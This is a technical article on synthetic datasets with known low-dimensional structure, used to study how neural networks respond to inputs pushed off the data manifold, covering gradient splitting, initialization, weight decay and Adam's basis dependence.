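# Synthetic datasets with known low-dimensional structure for studying off-manifold sensitivity

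## What it means to know the data manifold exactly

Off-manifold sensitivity is the degree to which a trained neural network's output changes when an input moves away from the low-dimensional surface on which the training data lie. The notion depends on the manifold hypothesis, the long-standing idea that data such as photographs fill only a thin part of the space of possible inputs. For example, a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in a 784-dimensional space. A random point in that space looks like static, whereas handwritten digits differ in slant, thickness and a modest number of other ways.

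Training compares the network's output with the right answer only at the data points. The network's behavior just beside them depends partly on its architecture and its random starting weights. *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (2026) describes part of the mechanism. Each step of gradient descent changes the weights entering a layer by multiples of the inputs that reached that layer. The directions to which the rest of the network responds are therefore combinations of past inputs, plus a remainder from the starting weights. If part of that remainder is perpendicular to every input to the layer, these updates never change it.

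This matters because the inputs a network receives after training seldom lie exactly where the training data lay. He, Tsai and Ward (2022) mention noise, limits on data collection, and shifts in the data after training in *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space*. It may also matter for adversarial perturbations, small input changes chosen to alter a network's output, since these can move an input off the surface as well as along it.

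Nobody can write down the data manifold for photographs. *Is your uncertainty map wrong, or is its target?* (2026) faces this problem in a study of uncertainty maps for medical images. Its results on real scans fit a geometric explanation, but some of them fit artefacts of the network equally well, and there is no true manifold to check against. The study therefore ran the same estimator on pictures of a blurred spot moving round a circular orbit. Those pictures have 1,024 pixels but only one way of varying, and a formula gives the direction of that variation at every point. The datasets in the following sections all offer this advantage in some form.

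### A circle in the plane

The data manifold is the low-dimensional surface on which all inputs of a dataset lie. One example is the unit circle in the plane. Its ambient dimension D, the number of input coordinates, is 2. Its intrinsic dimension d, the number of independent ways a data point can vary, is 1, because a single angle θ determines the point (cos θ, sin θ). Its codimension, D − d, is 1.

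At the point (1, 0), the tangent direction is vertical and the normal direction runs along the radius. A short step along the tangent stays on the circle to first order, so a step of 0.1 ends only about 0.005 outside it. An outward step of 0.1 along the normal ends the full 0.1 away. In general, the tangent directions at a data point form a space of d dimensions, the normal directions form one of D − d, and together they span the input space of D dimensions (Yamaç, Duman and colleagues, 2026, *Axiomatizing Neural Networks via Pursuit of Subspaces*).

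How far one can move along a normal before the nearest point on the manifold may stop being unique depends on the manifold's reach, the largest distance within which every point has a unique nearest point on the manifold. A flat subspace has no such limit. The reach of this circle is 1, because its centre is equally near to every point on the circle, while every other point in the plane has exactly one nearest point. The sharpest bend alone can also set the limit. Yamaç and colleagues observe that for the parabola y = x², points on the axis above height 1/2 have two nearest points each, so the reach is 1/2.

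Koulakis and Seibold (2026), in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, give a formula for the reach that does not require searching for ambiguous points. For each pair of points p and q on the manifold, the formula divides the squared distance between them by twice the distance from q to the tangent space through p. The reach is the smallest of these values over all pairs. On the unit circle, every pair gives exactly 1.

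The data do not determine a correct label off the manifold. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) point out in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* that even the best possible classifier has no defined output there, since every class has probability zero. A natural convention is to give each off-manifold point the label of its nearest point on the manifold. This works only where the nearest point is unique, which is guaranteed at distances smaller than the manifold's reach. The resulting function is constant along each normal, so its derivative in every normal direction is zero. *The Manifold-Index Model* (2026) uses this to show that the gradients of such functions lie entirely in the tangent space. This function is the reference case for what follows, but because it rests on a convention, a network can depart from it off the manifold without contradicting any training example.

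### Splitting the gradient

The input Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its inputs. For a single output it reduces to the input gradient g, a list of D slopes, one for each coordinate. Let T be a matrix with D rows and d columns, whose columns are tangent directions of length 1, perpendicular to one another. The matrix P = TT′, where T′ is T with rows and columns exchanged, then projects any vector onto the tangent space, and with I the identity matrix,

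g = Pg + (I − P)g

‖g‖² = ‖Pg‖² + ‖(I − P)g‖²

The squared lengths of the two parts add because the parts are perpendicular. Normal sensitivity is the size of (I − P)g or, for a function with several outputs, the size of the Jacobian after the same projection.

The matrix T comes from the dataset's generating map G, which turns a few latent factors, such as a position or an angle, into a full input. The derivatives of G with respect to the d factors span the tangent space. If G is a drawing program with no convenient formula, Koulakis and Seibold's method approximates each derivative by shifting one factor slightly up and slightly down, subtracting the two images and dividing by the total shift. These vectors usually differ in length and are not perpendicular, so they need orthonormalising before they can serve as the columns of T.

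For example, the saddle-shaped surface G(u, v) = (u, v, uv) in three dimensions has derivatives (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) at u = v = 1, which are not perpendicular. Subtracting from the second its projection on the first leaves (−½, 1, ½). Scaling the first derivative and this vector to length 1 gives the columns of T, (1, 0, 1)/√2 and (−1, 2, 1)/√6. If a network's gradient at this point is g = (2, 3, −1), with squared length 14, then its tangent part is Pg = (0, 1, 1), with squared length 2, and its normal part is (I − P)g = (2, 2, −2), with squared length 12. The normal share of the squared gradient is 12/14, or 86%.

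Skipping the orthogonalisation gives a wrong answer that looks reasonable. Multiplying g by JJ′, where the columns of J are the two raw derivatives, gives (1, 2, 3). This vector lies in the tangent plane, but it isn't the projection of g, and it is as long as g, which wrongly suggests that g has no normal part. Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, give the same warning for image generators and obtain T from a singular value decomposition, a standard routine that returns perpendicular columns. If the codimension is 1, it is simpler to find the single normal vector and subtract the component of g along it. Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025) work this out for the Swiss roll, a plane rolled up in three dimensions, in *Staying on the Manifold*.

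*Identifying Neural State Changes due to Gain versus Off-Manifold Displacement* (2026) examines what happens when an analyst overestimates d, the number of tangent dimensions. On average, each excess dimension absorbs only a small part of a normal displacement. On a curved manifold, though, the first excess dimension can be the direction in which the surface bends, and it then absorbs the normal direction of interest. A known generating map avoids this error because d is the number of latent factors, provided that no two of them produce the same change.

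### What chance alone would give

An 86% normal share sounds like a lot. Whether it is depends on a count of dimensions.

If g points in a uniformly random direction, then by symmetry each of its D coordinates carries 1/D of its squared length on average, in any set of perpendicular axes. If we choose axes so that d are tangent and D − d are normal, the expected normal share is (D − d)/D. For the saddle this is 1/3, well below 86%, though a single random gradient in three dimensions can easily have a normal share that high. For 28-dimensional data in 784 dimensions, the expected share is 756/784, or 96.4%. The same symmetry implies that the share follows a Beta distribution, whose standard deviation in this case is just under one percentage point.

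A measurement showing that 96% of the gradient is perpendicular to such data is therefore not evidence about the effect of training. Such percentages need a correction or a comparison. One correction is to divide the squared norm of each part by its number of dimensions, then compare ‖(I − P)g‖²/(D − d) with ‖Pg‖²/d. These two values are equal on average for a random gradient.

Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, show how much the interpretation can change. They trained a classifier on generated digits with ten latent factors and 1,024 pixels, and reported the tangent part of the gradient as a fraction of its length instead of its squared length. On that scale, chance is √(10/1024), or about 0.10. The untrained network scored at chance and the trained one averaged 0.31. Squaring 0.31 gives a tangent share of roughly 10%, so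 about 90% of the squared gradient still pointed off the manifold, compared with 99% expected by chance. Per dimension, the squared response was about eleven times as large along the manifold as perpendicular to it.

Comparison with an untrained network also helps avoid mistaking a fall in the normal share for a fall in normal sensitivity. The share can fall just because the tangent part of g grows. If the normal share starts at 96.4% and training only lengthens the tangent part, by a factor of about 2.6, the share drops to 80%, but the network responds to a push off the manifold exactly as it did before. The absolute size of (I − P)g before and after training is therefore needed to distinguish a network that has learned to ignore normal directions from one that has only learned its task.

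### Slope, distance and far-off inputs

Papers on off-manifold behaviour use the word "robustness" for at least three measurements, and a network can do well on one and badly on another.

The normal gradient at a data point measures how steeply the output changes as the input moves off the manifold. When an input leaves the manifold, the output changes by at most this slope times the distance travelled, according to a bound by He and colleagues. Srinivas and colleagues proved that for vanishingly small Gaussian noise, the normal component of the noise accounts for the same share of the mean squared output change as the normal component of the gradient does of the squared gradient norm. For larger noise, this equality requires assumptions about curvature.

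To first order, the distance to a changed decision along the normal is the winning class's lead over the runner-up, divided by the slope of that lead along the normal. Multiplying all of a network's outputs by ten makes the slope ten times larger but doesn't change the distance. The distance also depends on how many directions are searched. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) built data in 100 dimensions, with one direction that determined the label and noise in the other 99. The median distance to a changed decision was 2.5 along the informative direction, 12.4 within the 99 uninformative ones, and 102 within a random three-dimensional subspace of those 99. The noise fills the whole space, so the 99 directions are irrelevant to the label but not off-manifold. Comparing off-manifold distances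 would be misleading in the same way if the searches covered different numbers of directions, since that difference alone produced the eightfold gap between 12.4 and 102.

Searching only along normals can also miss nearly all the vulnerable points. *Manifold-driven decomposition for adversarial robustness* gives an example with data on a line segment in the plane, all of one class. The decision boundary runs high above the segment except at many narrow dips, where it comes close. A small perpendicular step from almost any data point doesn't reach the boundary, and a step along the segment never does, but a slanted step reaches the nearest dip. As the dips become narrower and more numerous, the share of points vulnerable to a purely normal attack goes to zero, while the share vulnerable to some attack of the same size is 1.

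A third question is how networks behave on inputs far from all data. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) studied networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and set negative ones to zero. They proved that, under a mild condition, scaling up almost any input far enough drives the network's confidence in some class towards 100%. The theorem needs unbounded inputs, so it does not apply directly to pixels. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) stayed within the pixel range, adjusting pure noise until a standard image classifier assigned it to a chosen class with over 90% confidence. By a measure of how many directions carry substantial variation, the resulting images filled about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions,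 compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class.

Neither result gives the slope at a data point. For example, the reference function from earlier is constant along every normal of a flat subspace, so its normal gradient is zero and no normal step changes its decision, but its confidence is the same a thousand units from the data as it is at the data.

### How the datasets differ

Codimension determines how much of a random gradient is, on average, normal to the manifold. A linear subspace or a curve padded with extra coordinates can have a codimension in the hundreds, in which case nearly all of a random gradient is normal. A sphere in 500 dimensions has codimension 1, so the normal share is only 0.2%. High codimension does not necessarily make a network fragile, however. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) describes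 networks that compress the directions irrelevant to their task and become more robust to off-manifold noise as the number of those directions grows.

Curvature limits the reach and makes the normal direction change from place to place. On the circle, the horizontal direction is normal at (1, 0) and tangent at (0, 1). So data in one region carry information about a direction that is off-manifold in another, which never happens on a flat subspace.

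Curvature and span are separate properties, although curved data often span the whole input space. The circle spans the plane because no direction in the plane is perpendicular to all its points. If the same circle lies in the first two of 100 coordinates, its curvature doesn't change, but the other 98 coordinate directions are perpendicular to every data point, so the weights on those coordinates receive no gradient from the data.

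The datasets also differ in whether the label depends on the normal coordinate, the position along the normal. He and colleagues assume that it does not, and under that assumption any response to a push along the normal is unwanted. When the two classes are concentric spheres, the label depends only on the radius, which is the normal coordinate, so a network that did not respond to changes along the normal could not tell the spheres apart.

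## Data on a linear subspace: weights that training never changes

When all training inputs lie on a linear subspace (a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface through the origin), the normal directions are the same at every data point, so gradient descent never changes the weights that act on those directions. A trained network's response to a push off the subspace therefore still depends on its random initial weights.

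### Why the weights keep their starting values

He and colleagues begin with linear regression. Choose coordinates so that each input consists of d coordinates x along the subspace and D − d coordinates y perpendicular to it. The model is

f(x, y) = a·x + b·y

where a and b are lists of weights. Every training input has y = 0, so the model's prediction on it is a·x, whatever b is. The loss therefore doesn't depend on b, its derivative with respect to b is zero, and gradient descent leaves b at its starting value b₀. Once a is right, every choice of b fits the data equally well. After training, the slope of f in the normal directions is b₀.

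The same fact holds without special coordinates. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (2017) points out that, for least squares, every gradient is a linear combination of the training inputs. If the weights start at zero and each update adds only multiples of past gradients, they therefore stay in the span of the inputs. This covers gradient descent on the full dataset, stochastic gradient descent (which uses a small batch at each step) and versions of both with momentum.

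A network with one hidden layer of m ReLU units computes

N(x) = u₁σ(w₁·x) + … + uₘσ(wₘ·x)

where x is now the whole input, σ sets negative values to zero, and each unit i has a list of input weights wᵢ and one output weight uᵢ. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss on one training input with respect to wᵢ is

L′ · uᵢ · σ′(wᵢ·x) · x

where L′ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output. The three factors before x are single numbers, so the gradient is a multiple of x. Summing over a batch gives a combination of inputs, all of which lie in the subspace. If nᵢ denotes the part of wᵢ perpendicular to the subspace, each training step adds zero to nᵢ.

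He and colleagues' Lemma 3.1 states this for ReLU networks of any depth, trained with full-batch or stochastic gradient descent. Depth makes no difference because only the first layer multiplies the input directly. The later layers affect the number that multiplies x in the gradient, but not the direction of x.

The nᵢ have no effect on training either. Since nᵢ·x = 0 for every training input, other values of nᵢ would give the same outputs and gradients. Replacing all of them after training would not change any prediction on the subspace.

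### How much sensitivity remains

In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) calculate the size of the remaining sensitivity. They draw each first-layer weight from a Gaussian with variance 1/D, set each output weight to +1/√m or −1/√m at random, and train only the first layer.

At a data point x₀, suppose that k of the m units are active, meaning that their input is not negative. The normal part of the network's gradient is then the sum of uᵢnᵢ over those k units. The nᵢ affected neither the training nor which units are active at x₀, so they are still independent random draws. The squared length of their weighted sum averages k(D − d)/(mD). Melamed and colleagues prove that the length itself is

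- at least √(k(D − d)/(2mD)), and
- at most √(2k(D − d)/(mD)),

each with probability at least 1 − e^(−(D − d)/16).

For 28-dimensional data in 784 dimensions with half the units active, the bounds are 0.49 and 0.98. Each fails with a probability of about 3 in 10²¹. The typical value is 0.69, with a standard deviation of about 3%.

Whether 0.69 is large depends on the size of the inputs and outputs. An input with coordinates all around 1 in size has length 28. Suppose the network's output there is 5, and the sign of the output determines the class. The logistic loss, which Melamed and colleagues use, has a slope below 0.01 at that output, so further training changes little. To first order, a push of length 5/0.69, about 7.2, normal to the subspace brings the output to zero. This push is about a quarter of the input's length and brings the input no closer to any example of the other class.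 The figure is only an estimate, since units can switch on or off along the way.

An untrained network with half its units active has the same normal gradient, about 0.69. In this setting, the normal sensitivity is present at initialization, and training can alter it only by changing which units are active at a given point. The tangent part of the gradient starts at about 0.13 and can grow as the network learns its task, which lowers the normal share of the gradient without lowering the normal sensitivity.

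Melamed and colleagues review earlier proofs that random networks are vulnerable to small adversarial perturbations. Daniely and Shacham (2020) proved this for random ReLU networks whose layers narrow sharply. Bubeck and colleagues (2021) removed the restriction on width for two-layer networks, and Bartlett and colleagues (2021) extended the result to a large family of networks of constant depth. Montanari and Wu (2022) then weakened the assumptions on width and on the type of unit. These proofs don't establish whether training removes the vulnerability. When the data lie on a linear subspace, training can't remove it by changing the first-layer weights that act on directions normal to the subspace, because those weights keep their random initial values.

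### One direction for every input

Melamed and colleagues construct a perturbation that changes the network's decision, which a steep gradient alone doesn't guarantee. Their Theorem 5.1 uses the same normal direction, up to sign, for every data point. For an input with a positive output, the perturbation is the sum of nᵢ over all units with negative output weights minus the sum over all units with positive output weights, scaled to a length that depends on the input. For an input with a negative output, the direction is reversed.

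The construction works because the sum that defines the push includes each unit's own nᵢ. Apart from the overall scaling, this term changes the unit's input by the squared length of nᵢ, about (D − d)/D, and the other units' terms together add or subtract a random amount of about √((D − d)m)/D. If the codimension D − d is much larger than m, the unit's own term is larger, so the push raises the input of every unit that lowers the output and reduces the input of every unit that raises it. With enough active units that lower the output, the output changes sign.

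For a network with m hidden units, the theorem requires a codimension of at least 32(m − 1)log(m²D). The example has a codimension of 756, so the theorem covers at most three hidden units, which require 567, while four require 906. Even a modest width of 100 would require a codimension of more than 64,000.

The bound on the perturbation's length is also loose. It is 8√2 · |N(x₀)| · (m/k′) · √(D/(D − d)), where k′ is the number of active units that push the output towards the other class. With three units, one of which counts towards k′, the bound is about 35 times the output, so even for an output of 1 it exceeds the length of an input of length 28. The theorem is informative mainly when D is very large, because an input's length grows as √D if its coordinates have a fixed size, while the bound doesn't grow with D if the output, the share of active units and the ratio of codimension to D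 stay fixed.

Melamed and colleagues call the condition on codimension a technical limitation of their proof, and a first-order calculation supports this. The normal gradient at a data point sums over the k active units, while the universal direction sums over all m. Because the two sums share k of their m random terms, the cosine of the angle between them is about √(k/m), or 0.71 with half the units active. At any such data point, the slope along the universal direction is then about 0.71 × 0.69, or 0.49, regardless of width. The calculation leaves out units switching on or off during a longer push, which the theorem's condition is meant to control.

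### Smaller starting weights and weight decay

Since the normal weights keep their starting values, smaller starting values reduce normal sensitivity in proportion. If the standard deviation of the first-layer weights is 1/(D√2) instead of 1/√D, Melamed and colleagues' upper bound on the normal gradient falls to 1/√D. In 784 dimensions, the starting weights are then about 40 times smaller and the normal gradient is at most 0.036.

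Weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each training step, where η is the step size and λ the strength of the penalty. The loss counteracts this shrinkage in the tangent weights, which the network needs to fit the data, but its gradient with respect to the normal weights is zero. After t steps the normal weights have shrunk by the factor (1 − ηλ)^t, and the bounds on the normal gradient shrink with them.

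This can take a long time. With η = 0.02 and λ = 0.005, the factor per step is 0.9999, so the normal weights halve about every 6,900 steps. After 10,000 steps, the bounds in the example fall from 0.49 and 0.98 to 0.18 and 0.36. The upper bound takes about 33,000 steps to reach 0.036.

The penalty also reduces accuracy. He et al. trained ReLU networks to fit a sum of sine waves on 5,000 points with three tangent and two normal coordinates. A stronger penalty reduced the response to random normal displacements but raised both training and test loss.

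Laus, Parkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks*, analyzed the same trade-off for networks without ReLU units. Their networks reconstruct a signal from a smaller number of measurements. The signals lie on a linear subspace, so the input measurements do too. They prove that, in training with weight decay, the error on the data first falls quickly to a level set by the penalty, and the response to normal directions then fades over a number of steps roughly proportional to 1/(ηλ), while the error stays small.

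They also prove a lower bound on the error without weight decay when the measurements are noisy. For signals with 200 coordinates, 100 measurements and a five-dimensional subspace, the leading terms of the two bounds are about 2.2 times the noise level with weight decay and 11.5 times without it. These figures omit the theorem's unspecified constants, so they show only the rough size of the benefit. In experiments with three-layer networks, the relative error on the data settled at about ten times λ. A penalty of λ = 0.0001 would leave a relative error of about 0.1%, but it would take longer than a stronger penalty to remove the normal response.

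But weight decay doesn't protect against every kind of adversarial perturbation. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) suggests that weight decay can make image classifiers more vulnerable by compressing their internal representations into fewer dimensions.

### When the later layers also train

In Melamed and colleagues' theorems, the output weights uᵢ are fixed. If they are trained too, the normal weights nᵢ still don't change, but the normal gradient can, because it is a sum of terms uᵢnᵢ. Doubling every output weight, for example, would double the gradient. Training can therefore increase or reduce the sensitivity that the starting weights created.

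He and colleagues studied this in deep linear networks, which multiply the input by L weight matrices in turn, with no ReLU units between them. Such a network computes a linear function w·x, where w is the product of all the matrices. For very small training steps and layers that start out balanced in size, their equations imply that the length of the normal part of w is proportional to ‖w‖^((L − 1)/L). This is because the first layer's normal weights are fixed, while each of the other L − 1 layers grows or shrinks as ‖w‖^(1/L). With L = 1 this is ordinary linear regression, and the normal part is constant.

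Suppose that there is one tangent and one normal coordinate, that the correct tangent weight is 1, and that the normal weight starts at 0.5. The rule gives these normal weights at the end of training:

| Number of layers | Tangent weight starts at 2 | Tangent weight starts at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.99 |

Training shrinks the later layers if the tangent weight starts too large and enlarges them if it starts too small, and normal sensitivity falls or rises with them. Greater depth strengthens both effects. He and colleagues prove that the normal part shrinks or grows in the same way in higher dimensions, for corresponding regions of starting weights. They call the reduction a regularization effect of depth and the increase a side effect.

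For deep ReLU networks, the proof gives only an upper bound on the response to a normal displacement. The bound contains the product of the sizes of the later weight matrices, so it too depends on how much those layers grow. It holds even if the later layers are narrower than the first. A narrow layer could in principle discard the normal signal, but the network cannot learn to do this from training data that contain no such signal. In the experiments, the mean squared change in output grew with the square of the displacement and with the square of the normal weights' starting size, as the bound predicts.

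### Seven points, 25 points and 28 dimensions

Melamed and colleagues' experiments also go beyond their theorems by training all layers. In the smallest experiment, seven evenly spaced points lie on the line from (−1, −1) to (1, 1). They trained a network with 100 hidden units until its output for every point was on the correct side of zero by at least 0.3. With standard starting weights, the decision boundary passed so close to the data that a small step perpendicular to the line crossed it. Dividing the starting weights by three moved the boundary much further away in that direction, and weight decay had a similar effect. The same pattern appeared in a network with five layers.

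Another experiment used a grid of 25 points on a plane in three dimensions, and both remedies again moved the boundary away from the data. In one version the plane was z = 0.5, which doesn't pass through the origin. Every input had a third coordinate of 0.5, so the weights on that coordinate received a gradient, as a bias term would, and the invariance didn't strictly hold. It did hold in a second version, with the grid on the plane z = 0. There, smaller starting weights or weight decay made the boundary almost perpendicular to the plane. Near the data, the network's decision was therefore almost constant along the normal, as in the reference function that gives each point the label of its nearest point on the manifold.

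Melamed and colleagues' most informative test used random points on a sphere inside a 28-dimensional subspace of a 784-dimensional space. They trained three-layer networks, dividing the first layer's initial weights by various factors. For each of 200 points, they then searched for the smallest perturbation that changed the network's decision. They searched separately within the subspace, perpendicular to it, and in any direction.

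Smaller starting weights increased the distance to a changed decision when the search was perpendicular to the subspace or unrestricted, but had almost no effect on the distance when the search stayed within the subspace. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, since a general gain in robustness would have increased all three distances. It also suggests that the unrestricted search had been using the perpendicular directions.

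### Why Adam changes the normal weights

The invariance depends on the training algorithm. Adam, a widely used alternative to plain gradient descent, divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. The gradient lies in the data subspace, but the update may not, because Adam rescales each coordinate separately.

In a simple example, the data lie on the line through the origin and (2, 1), so every input is s(2, 1) for some number s, and the correct output is 3s. A linear model with weights (w₁, w₂) fits perfectly whenever 2w₁ + w₂ = 3. Gradient descent starting from zero moves the weights along the data line to (1.2, 0.6), which has no component perpendicular to that line.

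Adam also receives gradients whose first coordinate is always twice the second. It divides each coordinate by its typical size, which removes this factor of two, so both weights move by the same amount. Ignoring a small constant that Adam adds to avoid division by zero, the weights end at (1, 1). They fit the data equally well but have a normal part of length 0.45, so Adam has created normal sensitivity where there was none. From a different start, it could have reduced normal sensitivity instead, since the data do not determine it.

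If the same data lay along the first coordinate axis, the second coordinate of the gradient would always be zero, so Adam would not change the corresponding weight. Adam also preserves the invariance on Melamed and colleagues' seven-point line, because the two coordinates of the gradient are equal there. It does not preserve the invariance for a general subspace at an angle to the axes.

Gradient descent does not depend on the axes in this way. Rotating the data and the starting weights together rotates its whole path, so Melamed and colleagues can assume without loss of generality that the subspace lies along the first d coordinates. *Optimization Geometry of Equivalent Brownian RKHS Representations* (2026) proves that Adam's path rotates or reflects with the data and starting weights only when the rotation or reflection reorders the coordinates, reverses their signs, or does both.

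*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) reports an experiment in which a general rotation changed the matrix that Adam fitted by about a third of its size, but changed the one that gradient descent fitted by less than one part in 10¹⁵.

The orientation of a synthetic dataset is therefore an experimental variable. If the data lies in the first 28 of 784 coordinates, training with Adam leaves the normal weights unchanged, but it changes them if the same data is randomly rotated first.

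The cause is that each coordinate is rescaled separately, since adaptive methods that rescale whole directions can keep these weights fixed. *To Each Optimizer a Norm, To Each Norm its Generalization* (2020) shows that Adagrad, a related algorithm, stays in the span of the data if it rescales with a full matrix. The usual coordinate-by-coordinate version has no such guarantee. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) keeps the coordinate-wise algorithm but first changes the coordinates, using directions computed from the gradients, so that Adam's result no longer depends on how the data are rotated. On a linear subspace, those directions would separate tangent from normal weights, and the normal weights would again stay fixed.

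### Whether longer training would help

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, object that the effect disappears if training continues for long enough. The logistic loss never quite reaches zero, so the trained weights keep growing, and the fixed weights normal to the subspace become negligible beside them. In the limit, the direction of the weights is a combination of the training inputs, which has no normal component. On this view, the vulnerability that Melamed and colleagues describe results from starting with large weights and stopping training early.

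The objection is correct about the limit, but networks approach that limit very slowly. The slope of the logistic loss falls roughly as e^(−N), where N is the output, so at a fixed step size, raising the output from 5 to 10 takes on the order of e⁵, or about 150, times as many steps. If the normal gradient is unchanged, doubling the output only doubles the distance to a changed decision. Relatedly, Melamed and colleagues observe that training effectively stops once the outputs of the least confident data points reach the order of log²(D).

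Haldar and colleagues argue that sensitivity learned from the data is a more important source of off-manifold vulnerability than weights that training never changes. Their points form clusters, and a random shift moves each cluster slightly off a common linear subspace. All points in a cluster have the same label, so the shift carries information about the label, and the weights on the normal directions receive a gradient. In simulations with 1,000 points of intrinsic dimension 100, smaller starting weights and weight decay made the networks only slightly more robust. Both remedies work by shrinking weights that get no gradient, whereas here the network learns part of its sensitivity to the normal directions from the data.

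## A linear subspace with a little noise around it

Real data can lie close to a linear subspace, though never exactly in one. He et al. measured the variance of MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, along perpendicular directions ordered from most to least variable. The largest variance was 5.26 × 10¹⁶ times the smallest. A ratio that large means the smallest variance is zero up to rounding error, as expected when some corner pixels are black in every image. When He et al. altered a trained network's first-layer weights along the least variable direction, the output for an image of a 2 changed only when they also moved the image in that direction.

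Many other directions in such data have small but nonzero variance. With any variance at all, normal weights no longer stay fixed at their starting values, because the data determine a best value for every weight. But that value may be far from zero, and gradient descent may take a very long time to reach it.

### A best value set by chance

Linear regression shows where the best value comes from. The model is again f(x, y) = ax + by, here with one coordinate x along the subspace and one, y, perpendicular to it. Each training input now has y = sz, where s is the size of the noise and z is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The correct output g(x) depends only on x, so b should ideally be zero.

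The prediction on a training input is ax + bsz. Let r = g(x) − ax be the part of the correct output that the best straight line in x leaves over. Least squares chooses b so that bsz matches r as closely as possible. To leading order, this gives

b = (average of rz) / (s × average of z²)

Since z is independent of x, the average of rz would be zero over infinitely many examples. Over n examples it typically misses zero by R/√n, where R is the standard deviation of r. The average of z² is close to 1, so the typical size of b is

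R / (s√n)

He et al. prove a bound of this order for any number of tangent and normal directions and for linear networks of any depth. The bound holds with high probability when n is large.

One of their simulations uses s = 0.05, n = 10,000 and g(x) = π sin(πx), with x spread evenly between −1 and 1. The best slope in x is then 3 and R is 1.39, so b is typically 1.39/(0.05 × 100), or about 0.28. This nonzero b comes from a chance correlation between the noise and the part of the sine curve that a straight line cannot fit. If g were a straight line, R and b would both be zero.

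The fitted weight b grows as the noise shrinks. At s = 0.005, b is typically 2.8, almost as steep as the slope along the data. Bringing it back to 0.28 would take a hundred times as many examples, because n has to grow as 1/s² to keep b constant. Testing on new data with the same noise would hardly reveal the problem, because a displacement of size s changes the output by only R/√n, about 0.014, whatever s is, while a displacement of length 1 would change it by 2.8.

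### How long gradient descent takes

Let b* be the fitted value and η the step size. Gradient descent on half the mean squared error multiplies the remaining error b − b* by about 1 − ηs² at each step, so the number of steps needed to fit b grows as 1/s². The error in a shrinks by the same rule, with the variance of x, here 1/3, in place of s².

With s = 0.05 and η = 0.5, removing 99% of the initial error takes about 25 steps for a and 3,700 for b. A larger step size would speed up b, but a diverges if η exceeds 6, and even at that limit b would need about 300 steps.

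He and colleagues point out that whether the extra training is worthwhile depends on s√n. In the example, s√n is 5 and b* is small, so further training improves a normal weight that started at 1. With s = 0.001, s√n is only 0.1 and b* is typically about 14, so it is better to stop early and keep the starting weight of 1.

Depth can add a second delay. In a version of the example run by He and colleagues, a ten-layer linear network started with a slope of −2 along the data, although the correct slope is positive. As the slope rose, it stayed near zero for about 60,000 iterations, because the product of ten small factors barely responds to a change in any one of them. The tangent weight then converged quickly, while the normal weight needed another long period. In a six-layer linear network, the normal weights still converged slowly when training used small random batches.

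### ReLU networks need far more data

He and colleagues repeated the test with ReLU networks, using the same sum of sine waves as their weight-decay experiment. They initialized every first-layer weight on a normal coordinate to 1, added noise of various sizes to the normal coordinates of the training inputs, and trained for 100 passes through the data. They then moved test inputs along the normals by random amounts of a fixed scale and measured the mean squared change in output.

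This measure fell roughly as 1/s² as the training noise grew, just as the square of R/(s√n) does for a linear model. More data reduced it much less than in the linear case, where the same square falls as 1/n. For ReLU networks the measure fell as 1/n^β, with β between 0.33 and 0.46 across thirty combinations of depth and codimension. Averaged over codimensions 1 to 10, β was 0.37 for networks with two layers of weights, 0.40 for four and 0.43 for six. β showed no trend with codimension.

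Reducing the measure tenfold takes ten times as much data for a linear model and about 320 times as much for a ReLU network with β = 0.4. He and colleagues fitted these exponents to experimental results rather than deriving them. If the number of passes over the data was fixed here too, larger datasets also meant more training steps, so the exponents may partly reflect slow convergence.

### When the low-variance directions carry the label

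So far, the label has not depended on the normal coordinates, and the ideal network would ignore them. If the label does depend on them, slow convergence causes the opposite problem, and the network relies on them too little.

Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, ask why dimension reduction has not made networks robust in practice, as it should if surplus dimensions make them vulnerable. Their explanation involves low-variance directions that are still useful, which they call off-manifold even though the data vary along them. In one of their examples, wing length varies widely and separates most birds from insects, but some insects have longer wings than the smallest birds. The beak varies much less and distinguishes the remaining cases.

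The most robust linear classifier can be the one whose gradient lies entirely in the low-variance direction. Suppose that birds have y = 0.1 and insects y = −0.1, and that the two classes overlap in x between −1 and 1, with birds extending further to the right and insects further to the left. A linear classifier ax + by, with a and b positive, classifies every point correctly when b > 10a. At b = 11a, its boundary is only about 0.009 from the nearest points. Setting a = 0 gives the best boundary, which is 0.1 from every point. Training cannot increase this distance further, because it is already half the gap between the classes.

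Haldar and colleagues prove, for logistic regression and two-layer linear networks, that gradient descent approaches this solution slowly. They assume that the weights stay within a bounded region, since otherwise the logistic loss on separable classes has no finite minimum. The number of steps needed for the weights on the low-variance direction grows as the square of the ratio of the two standard deviations. If the data vary 20 times as much along x as along y, the weights on y take on the order of 400 times as many steps. As in He and colleagues' regression, the high-variance direction limits the step size to one that is far too small for the low-variance direction.

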